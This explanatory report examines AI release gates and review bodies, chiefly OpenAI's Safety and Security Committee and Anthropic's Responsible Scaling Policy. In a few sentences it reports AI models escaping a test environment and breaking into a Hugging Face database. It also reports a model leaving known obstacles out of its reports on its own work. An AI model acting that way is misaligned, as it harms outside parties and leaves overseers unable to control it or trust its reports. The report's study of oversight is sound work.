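# Release gates and independent review committees for AI models: do they delay releases, and how can a real gate be told from a formality?

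## What is a release gate, and who takes part in one?

A release gate is a required decision point at which a named person or body can stop the release of an AI model. Companies that build the most capable models, called "frontier" models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They use gates to hold back a dangerous model until they have made it safe enough. Before a launch, staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. A review committee then examines the results and either decides on the release or advises the person who does. Most of these committees consist of company staff and executives. A few have independent members, meaning reviewers whom the company does not employ and whose income and committee seat do not depend on the release, though companies often use "independent" more loosely.

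The rules of a gate usually appear in a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of ability requires. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the evaluation organisation METR. Nine had set conditions under which they would halt a deployment. Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA had not, so a company can have a safety framework without having a gate.

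A release gate is a formality if the company would release the same models at the same times without its reviewers, even if the gate has a charter, a chair and minutes. This test is hard to apply from outside the company, because an outsider sees only what was released with the gate in place and can't see what would have been released without it.

### From the end of training to launch

Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Larch and wants to launch it on 1 March. The steps in this invented example follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out who does what. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but its two review bodies still appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

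The company's own researchers produce the first evidence. They run Larch through automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the ability to speed up AI research. They use their best tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. For each test, they have set in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and it then needs adequate safeguards before deployment. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a new kind of threat, which requires safeguards even during development. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose Larch reaches High for cyberattack.

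Staff write this up in a Capabilities Report. Because Larch has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well each safeguard worked in testing, and the remaining ("residual") risk.

Outsiders can add only evidence here, though their findings can embarrass a company. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the cyber abilities of its Astra model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November it signed agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI also judges whether a deployment warrants outside testing.

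Some companies now want to expand the reports into safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a test report, which can just list scores, it has to explain how the scores support a conclusion, so a reviewer can challenge the reasoning. Engineers developed the method for mature technical systems, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, doubt that it will work as well for frontier AI. A safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and they warn that it may create a false sense of safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, so the term can cover documents of very different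 rigour.

The reports go to a staff safety group, which at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The group can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower launch. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. In Larch's case, the group learns that hired attackers got past the filter on hacking requests in an afternoon, and it recommends holding the launch for four weeks while engineers rebuild the filter.

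Then an executive decides. At OpenAI this is the chief executive or a designee, who may accept the residual risk and launch. Under the framework, leadership can decide without the staff group, which can object but has no power to "filibuster".

The Abu Dhabi company G42 also has insiders review the work of insiders. Its governance board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. All four hold company posts, so none is independent by the definition above. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42 90% for having a management risk committee and 75% for its protocol on go/no-go decisions. Those scores measure whether the company has a procedure on paper.

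The board of directors sits above the executive and often has a safety committee. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee, whose powers the framework doesn't fully describe. Under the 2025 text, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision "where necessary". The text doesn't require the committee's approval before a launch, so on that text alone, the executive's decision is the gate.

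If Larch goes out, the company publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and their results. These cards can be frank about a model's flaws. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists several ways in which the model did worse than its predecessor, including a greater tendency to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its own work. A card explains what the company found and why it released the model, but not necessarily what the reviewers advised. OpenAI promises the public only its reasoning for the decision, though employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation. Outside checks seldom fill this gap. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that such checks go beyond model tests and security certificates to cover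 a company's governance.

### How the same objection can end

The staff group's objection to Larch is a good one, but its effect depends on what power stands behind it.

| Arrangement | Meaning | What happens to Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Reviewers give a view; someone else decides | The chief executive reads the objection, then either holds Larch or launches it on 1 March |
| Veto | Reviewers can refuse, and the release cannot go ahead while they do | Larch stays unreleased until the filter satisfies the reviewers |
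| Delay | Reviewers can postpone a release for a time but cannot refuse it for good | The launch moves to 29 March; after that the chief executive may go ahead, good filter or not |
| Conditional approval | Reviewers agree to a release on stated terms | Larch launches on 1 March with its hacking-related abilities switched off, and the full version follows when the filter passes |
| Override | Executives or a board release against the reviewers' advice | Larch launches on 1 March with the old filter, and the objection stays in a file |

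A decision-maker who disagrees with the reviewers' advice can override it. Even a veto can be overridden if the board has the power to lift it.

Ranking reviewers by their formal powers can mislead. Advisers have as much influence as they would with a veto for as long as the executive always follows their advice. A reviewer with a veto may never use it if they need the chief executive's goodwill to keep their seat. Conditional approval is the hardest of these powers to see from outside, because it can change a release a great deal without leaving a refusal in the record. Larch would still have launched on the day the company planned.

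### What counts as a release

The word "release" covers several acts. In an ordinary public release, people use the model over the internet while it runs on computers the company controls, so the company can watch for misuse, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. A limited release goes only to chosen customers. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos to approved organisations.

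Releasing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a bigger step. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the weights back. OpenAI therefore counts a release of weights as a change that can require a new review, even for a model already on sale, and its testers are supposed to retrain the model themselves to see what an attacker could get from it.

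Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff or systems, whether or not a public release follows. Companies often use their newest models internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how they make these decisions than about public launches. Internal models can also affect people outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, in versions the public could not use, had escaped their test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*). OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. If Larch's makers have no such review and their engineers have been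 using it since December, the gate on 1 March controls only who else can use it.

### Why build a gate, and why weaken it

A working gate costs money. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The stricter security caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also says its new requirements slow its releases.

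The law is part of the reason to accept such burdens. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to both. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding. The threshold for a disaster is lower than in the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But OpenAI still decides what risk is acceptable. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that the American state laws set no minimum standard for the safety practices that companies must describe.

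The evidence on investors and staff is thinner. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a commentary on OpenAI's first framework, suggests that clear rules could prevent internal strife and steady the company for its users, employees and investors. That is plausible, since OpenAI had just been through a public fight over its governance, but it is a commentator's guess, and investors are not on record as asking for such rules. The commentary also says that OpenAI's early decision to hold back its GPT-2 model often looked like a publicity stunt, so caution can also be good advertising. A reputation for caution can matter legally too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and a company facing such a suit would want a record of objections it had heeded. Some of the people who run these companies are also sincerely afraid of what their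 models could do. That fear probably explains some of the caution, but outsiders cannot measure how much.

Launch schedules weigh against holding a release. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, and they argue that competition speeds up deployment and can cut spending on safety. At that pace, the four weeks that the staff group wants for Larch would take up about a quarter of the time between major releases. Delay can also put a lot of money at stake. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before its rival Anthropic listed on the stock market, and while OpenAI was itself raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing does not prove that anyone hurried the review, but OpenAI had scrapped the previous version less than two months earlier, and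 a second hold at that point would have been expensive.

A company's release rules can also make allowances for competition. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. A reasonable argument for this clause is that one company's restraint prevents less harm once a dangerous ability is freely available. But each release made on this reasoning can become the next company's excuse, and the company that wants to launch decides whether the conditions are met. If a rival released a model with Larch's hacking skills and a worse filter on 20 February, Larch's own filter would be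 as weak as the day before, but it would be harder to argue for waiting four weeks.

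## What can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stop, and how independent is it?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the formal power to stop OpenAI from releasing any model, even one that has passed all of the company's own tests. This power comes from terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in October 2025, when OpenAI split into a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. The PBC builds and sells the models. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC, and the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't include the SSC's power to stop a release and leaves launch decisions to the chief executive.

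### From advice to oversight

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, when the company had just begun training a new frontier model. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Six of its nine original members worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive and a director, and five senior staff, including the chief scientist and the head of Preparedness, the team that tested models for dangerous abilities. The other three members were directors Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman.

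Two outsiders, Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter, joined the committee over the summer. Nakasone is a retired US Army general. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, where he studies AI safety and robustness. Altman was still a committee member when OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment.

Altman left the committee in September, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the SSC as an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. The staff members were no longer listed either. The committee could now delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed", but it shared this authority with the full board, where Altman still had a seat. It also relied on company leaders to brief it on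 the safety tests of "major" models. One of its first cases was o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that the SSC had reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, but did not say whether the committee had asked for any changes.

The SSC then came close to losing its authority over the business. Under a plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, a PBC would have run the company while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the plan, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more say than any minority shareholder. The attorneys general agreed not to object to a restructuring only after OpenAI had made 20 concessions, several of which concern the SSC.

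### The California memorandum, clause by clause

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement between the state and the nonprofit. Neither side can end it alone, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles any disputes about it.

Under paragraph 8, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule covers the decisions of SSC members. This is a real departure from the normal practice in a public benefit corporation, where directors balance the public purpose against shareholders' interests. But outsiders can't observe a director's reasons, and the mission is broad. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.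 A director who sincerely believes that humanity will do better if OpenAI builds AGI before its rivals could vote for a quick launch while considering only the mission. OpenAI's 2023 mission statement included a commitment to AI that "safely benefits humanity". The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, reports that the word "safely" was missing from a later tax filing.

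Paragraph 9 lets the SSC keep the authority that the nonprofit's board gave it in a written resolution of 15 September 2024. It also requires the nonprofit and the PBC to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. An approval right ought to mean that a launch waits until the committee agrees to it. However, the right has to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI hasn't described that practice in any detail. Perhaps executives used to brief the committee and go ahead unless it objected, in which case the contract may preserve only that arrangement. The difference would matter if Larch, the invented model from the first section, were due to launch on 1 March and the SSC had not yet met. Larch would have to wait under a true approval right, but would launch on schedule if the committee had only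 a right to object.

Under paragraph 10, the chair of the SSC must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not be a director of the PBC. The chair can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the information that the PBC's board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about the safety and security of AI. This access is useful because it doesn't depend on an executive choosing what to include in a briefing for the SSC. But if staff notice a problem and nobody takes it to the PBC's board, the chair won't learn of it this way.

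Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee could halt Larch's release even if the model had scored below "High" on every test, so its job is wider than checking that staff have followed the framework. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

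On its face, this is a veto. It has no time limit, and no clause allows the chief executive or the PBC's board to overrule it. The Foundation's full board may be able to, since a board can usually take back powers it has delegated to a committee. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but it doesn't need the attorney general's consent.

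Under paragraph 13, the PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, research, models and services it reasonably requires, free of charge. The nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable, and the PBC can't cancel the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. The SSC could use this arrangement to borrow engineers and repeat a test it didn't trust, provided the nonprofit's board was willing to make the request.

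Under paragraph 14, OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one director besides the SSC's chair served only on the nonprofit's board. California's text refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to give up the PBC seat. Delaware's version, as summarised in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), requires only that two directors, including the chair, not serve on the PBC's board. OpenAI met the requirement by appointing a new director, and even its critics accept that this counts.

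All of this depends on someone being willing to enforce it. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle step in if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. They would need to know what the SSC had done, but the memorandum's schedule of regular meetings does not include the SSC. It lets California meet members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior PBC staff every quarter. California sued both the Foundation and the PBC in November 2026. Its two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so the case does not directly test the memorandum. OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking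 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What OpenAI has not published

The contract in paragraph 9 is the most important document here because it is the one that binds the company that releases the models. The attorney general is entitled to a copy and to any material amendments, but the public has never seen it. OpenAI has also withheld the 2024 resolution that defines the SSC's authority and the agreement on resources.

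As a result, outsiders can't tell how far "safety and security" extends. For example, it is unclear whether the SSC must approve a large training run or the use of a new model by OpenAI's own engineers. The committee could argue that it must, because paragraph 9 describes oversight of processes for "model development and deployment", which seems broad enough to include training. The PBC could respond that the strongest measure named in paragraph 11 is halting a release.

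In a follow-up signed by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, Not For Private Gain (2026) asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. This is a harder case because such a deal may not involve a new model, yet it may decide what an existing model is used for and with which safeguards. The follow-up also asks OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing. OpenAI could settle most of these questions by publishing the relevant passages, and a definition of "safety and security" seems unlikely to reveal a commercial secret.

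### Two rulebooks

The SSC comes last in the Preparedness Framework's decision process, after the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes its recommendation and leadership decides. The committee learns about a case largely from the executives whose decision it is supposed to check.

The framework dates from April 2025, six months before the memorandum, and OpenAI promised in it to review the text at least once a year. But as Not For Private Gain pointed out, by September 2026 the framework still didn't mention the split between the nonprofit and the PBC, or the SSC's power to halt a release. Much of the text goes back to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

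The closest thing to an update is OpenAI's November account of its risk management, in which staff determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and the SSC has oversight. The word "may" leaves open who chooses which cases are escalated. OpenAI now also requires a safety review between stages, which is a firmer commitment, but requiring a review doesn't necessarily require the SSC's approval.

The framework leaves the launch decision with the chief executive, but the memorandum lets the SSC stop a launch. The memorandum should prevail in a dispute because it is a binding agreement, whereas OpenAI can rewrite the framework whenever it likes. The framework may matter more day to day, because an employee planning a launch will follow the document that lists the steps, and those steps don't include getting the SSC's approval. In May, seven months after agreeing to the SSC's halting power, OpenAI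 (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

It is hard to judge how much this mismatch matters in practice, because the contract may contain its own procedure. If it does, the SSC could be approving every major launch under rules that the public framework leaves out. If it doesn't, the committee has to notice a problem and intervene after the launch date has been set.

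### Two boards with nearly the same directors

OpenAI has not employed any of the committee's known members since September 2024, which meets part of the definition of an independent member. The definition also requires that neither their income nor their seat depend on the release, which is harder to establish.

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the PBC, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades OpenAI's first year under the memorandum. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition probably made the website. Its makers cite as their own a May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the coalition wrote to him that month asking him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance guarded against conflicts of interest, according to the Economic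 Security Project.

Nine people thus have to serve the mission on one board and, on the other, also look after the company's investors except in safety matters. Paragraph 8 resolves the conflict in law by excluding money from safety decisions, but this is harder to do in practice. A director might approve a budget that assumes revenue from a spring launch, then the next day have to consider delaying the launch as though the budget did not exist. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the two sets of duties, given by outside lawyers and the PBC's own chief compliance officer.

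If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve on the SSC, three of its five members are also directors of the PBC. If the SSC decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of one of those three to win a vote.

Boards also usually choose who sits on their committees. Nothing in the memorandum stops the board from removing an SSC member who displeases the other directors, and the nine directors who sit on both boards could outvote the two who sit on only one. The memorandum does require the SSC's chair to stay off the PBC's board, so none of the nine could become chair without resigning from that board.

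Investors have limited power over who sits on the SSC. Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that the PBC's shareholders can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. But the Foundation held about 26% of the shares at the restructuring. If it voted against a removal, and each share carried one vote, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. A director removed from the PBC board could still keep the Foundation seat, and with it a place on the SSC.

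Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence that D'Angelo held a personal stake in the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. The evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also held stakes in Cerebras. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a software company that OpenAI lists as a partner. In July 2026 two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Not For Private Gain noted that their companies are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

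These ties are not evidence that anyone has voted against their conscience. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models may want a faulty one held back more than anyone else does. D'Angelo's stake in a chip supplier bears most directly on the SSC's decisions, because he was a member in 2024 and the supplier benefits when OpenAI grows. But the stake's value depends far more on how well OpenAI does overall than on the date of one launch. Paragraph 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the weakness is that the PBC's board decides for itself which relationships could compromise a director's judgment.

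The Foundation has a financial interest of its own. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The incentive is real but probably weak for any single decision, because a four-week delay hardly affects a 15-year target, a catastrophe would wipe out the value of the shares, and the proceeds would go to the Foundation's charitable work. The incentive might matter more if the SSC were considering a year-long halt.

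### Part-time reviewers and their sources

The directors on the SSC serve part-time. Not For Private Gain reports no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the PBC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, five months after the restructuring, and its known recruits work on grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September.

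Taylor was asked at the *Musk v. Altman* trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". His answer confirms that the SSC has no researchers at the nonprofit to call on. The campaigners take it as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the nonprofit as an overseer, but it is weak evidence for that because the question was about research.

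The SSC therefore depends on people whom the PBC employs and can dismiss. When OpenAI remade the committee in 2024, it promised regular contact with the company's safety and security teams, but those teams have changed a great deal since. OpenAI broke up four safety-focused teams in roughly two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The last was Preparedness, which it dissolved shortly before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness only that February, and Altman had called him "by far the best candidate", The Decoder reported in *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The SSC has now lost an obvious group to question, one whose head at the time sat on the original committee. OpenAI may still test as much as before, since a company can dissolve a team and keep its people and their work.

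OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026. The following week they wrote to the SSC and the SAG, warning in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, and the other two had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. They deny leaking to the press and say that they dealt with outside organisations as their jobs required. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, and it can't establish how widespread the fear is. But if even some staff have become more cautious, the SSC would struggle to notice, because it has few other ways to learn what they know.

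The committee may have more staff than OpenAI has disclosed. Paragraph 13 entitles the nonprofit to ask for PBC staff, and OpenAI could have assigned some to the SSC without announcing it. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the number of people who work for the committee.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

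Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. A footnote to the announcement commits him, "as a Senior Technical Advisor", to recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That is his government title, so the recusal evidently applies to his work there and not to the SSC's decisions. While he helps oversee OpenAI, he can't evaluate its models or its rivals' models for the government, which loses his expertise in that work.

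Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, though he calls these figures subjective and unstable. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so his statement doesn't read like company publicity. He writes that his joining neither endorses nor criticizes OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also writes that the committee's other members take the issues seriously. His concern about the risk makes that assessment informative, though he wrote it on the day of his appointment.

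The Foundation says its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, made weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over safety. Both descriptions can be true. OpenAI left the second seat empty for more than ten months, then gave it to someone who had publicly estimated a substantial chance of disaster. A company that only wanted a quiet committee would not have chosen him, though he is just one of its five members.

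### How the critics rate the committee, and the missing report

Just before that appointment, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with each commitment in the memorandum. These are its ratings for the clauses relevant to the SSC.

| Commitment | Rating, September 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts on safety (¶8) | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the PBC's charter, but the year's incidents cast doubt on the company's priorities |
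| Approval right by contract (¶9) | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract |
| Chair's seat and observation rights (¶10) | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still chair and presumably has the rights |
| Power to halt releases (¶11) | Compliant | Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice formally requested delays |
| Staff and resources (¶13) | Potentially noncompliant | No visible staff for oversight |
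| Second nonprofit-only director (¶14) | To be determined | Nobody appointed at the time |
| Annual public report (¶17) | To be determined | No report published |

"Presumed" here means that the campaigners had seen no sign of a breach but could not check. They gave a plain "compliant" only to the power to halt releases. OpenAI had not volunteered the evidence for that power, which came out under oath in an unrelated lawsuit. This rating helps OpenAI's case the most, since the campaigners had good reason to be strict.

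The annual report would be the natural place to fill these gaps. Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress towards its mission. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, and there was no sign of a first report by early December 2026. The memorandum sets no calendar date, so OpenAI could argue that the report isn't late. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover when the SSC had used its powers, what resources it had, and how the company had informed it of safety incidents. OpenAI can leave all of that out, because paragraph 17 doesn't require the report to mention the SSC.

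## Who can stop a release at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI?

Executives and other insiders make the release decisions at all five companies, as far as their published rules show. None of the five companies describes a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose outside directors can halt any release. Anthropic comes closest, because its policy requires outsiders' consent in one special case.

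*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies it covered use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Anthropic's current policy is much more specific about who decides than the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

### Anthropic's two deciders

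Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Its main document is the Risk Report, which describes what the company's models can do, how well the safeguards work, and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

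The report and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Directors and trustees therefore normally see the staff's objections only after the decision has been made.

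The policy gives the decision to both the chief executive and the RSO, and lists approving "relevant" deployments among the RSO's duties, so an RSO who refused should be able to block a release. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and the RSO is an employee with no stated job protection from the chief executive. Neither decider is independent. Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, the RSO in October 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Amodei with about 245 million shares and Kaplan with about 242 million, so if Kaplan still has the post, both deciders have large financial stakes in the company.

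Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each launch. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A model that Anthropic considers a modest upgrade could therefore launch on 1 March and might not be covered by a Risk Report until May. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so staff may be using the model before the analysis is published.

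The special case concerns "marginal risk", the risk that a company's models add when other companies' models are already dangerous. Suppose Larch could help criminals break into hospitals, but two rivals already sold models that were just as good at it. Anthropic might argue that releasing Larch would make little difference. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Either could refuse, and this is the only place in the policy where people outside management have something like a veto over a release.

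The safeguard doesn't apply if Amodei and the RSO conclude that Larch is safe enough regardless of what rivals do, though they could be wrong about that too, with equally bad consequences. The policy also doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy by the research organisation GovAI, says approval is needed when a decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. In version 3.4, partial reliance triggers only extra analysis in the report, so executives could proceed without a vote if the argument was a secondary reason.

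### What outside reviewers and staff can do

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters. Since version 3.2, which Anthropic (2026) adopted in April, the Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and can publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information.

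These reviewers come closer to the definition of independence than Anthropic's executives do, but they have no power over a release. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. In an ordinary case, their comments could arrive about five weeks after Amodei and the RSO had decided. Anthropic plans to work towards finishing these reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require it. That would help most in marginal-risk cases, where the board and the Trust have a decision to make.

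Staff can't stop Larch, but at least 200 of them receive the final report without redactions, so executives who misrepresented the evidence would be doing so in front of many colleagues who had read the same report. Any employee can also anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and the board gets a summary of such reports every quarter. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed its procedures. That check could establish that the two required people approved a release, but it doesn't assess whether their decision was correct.

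### Choosing directors and blocking a release

The Trust's main power is over the board. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic added a special class of shares, Class T, to an ordinary public benefit corporation. Only the trustees hold these shares, which let them elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Amodei doesn't choose them.

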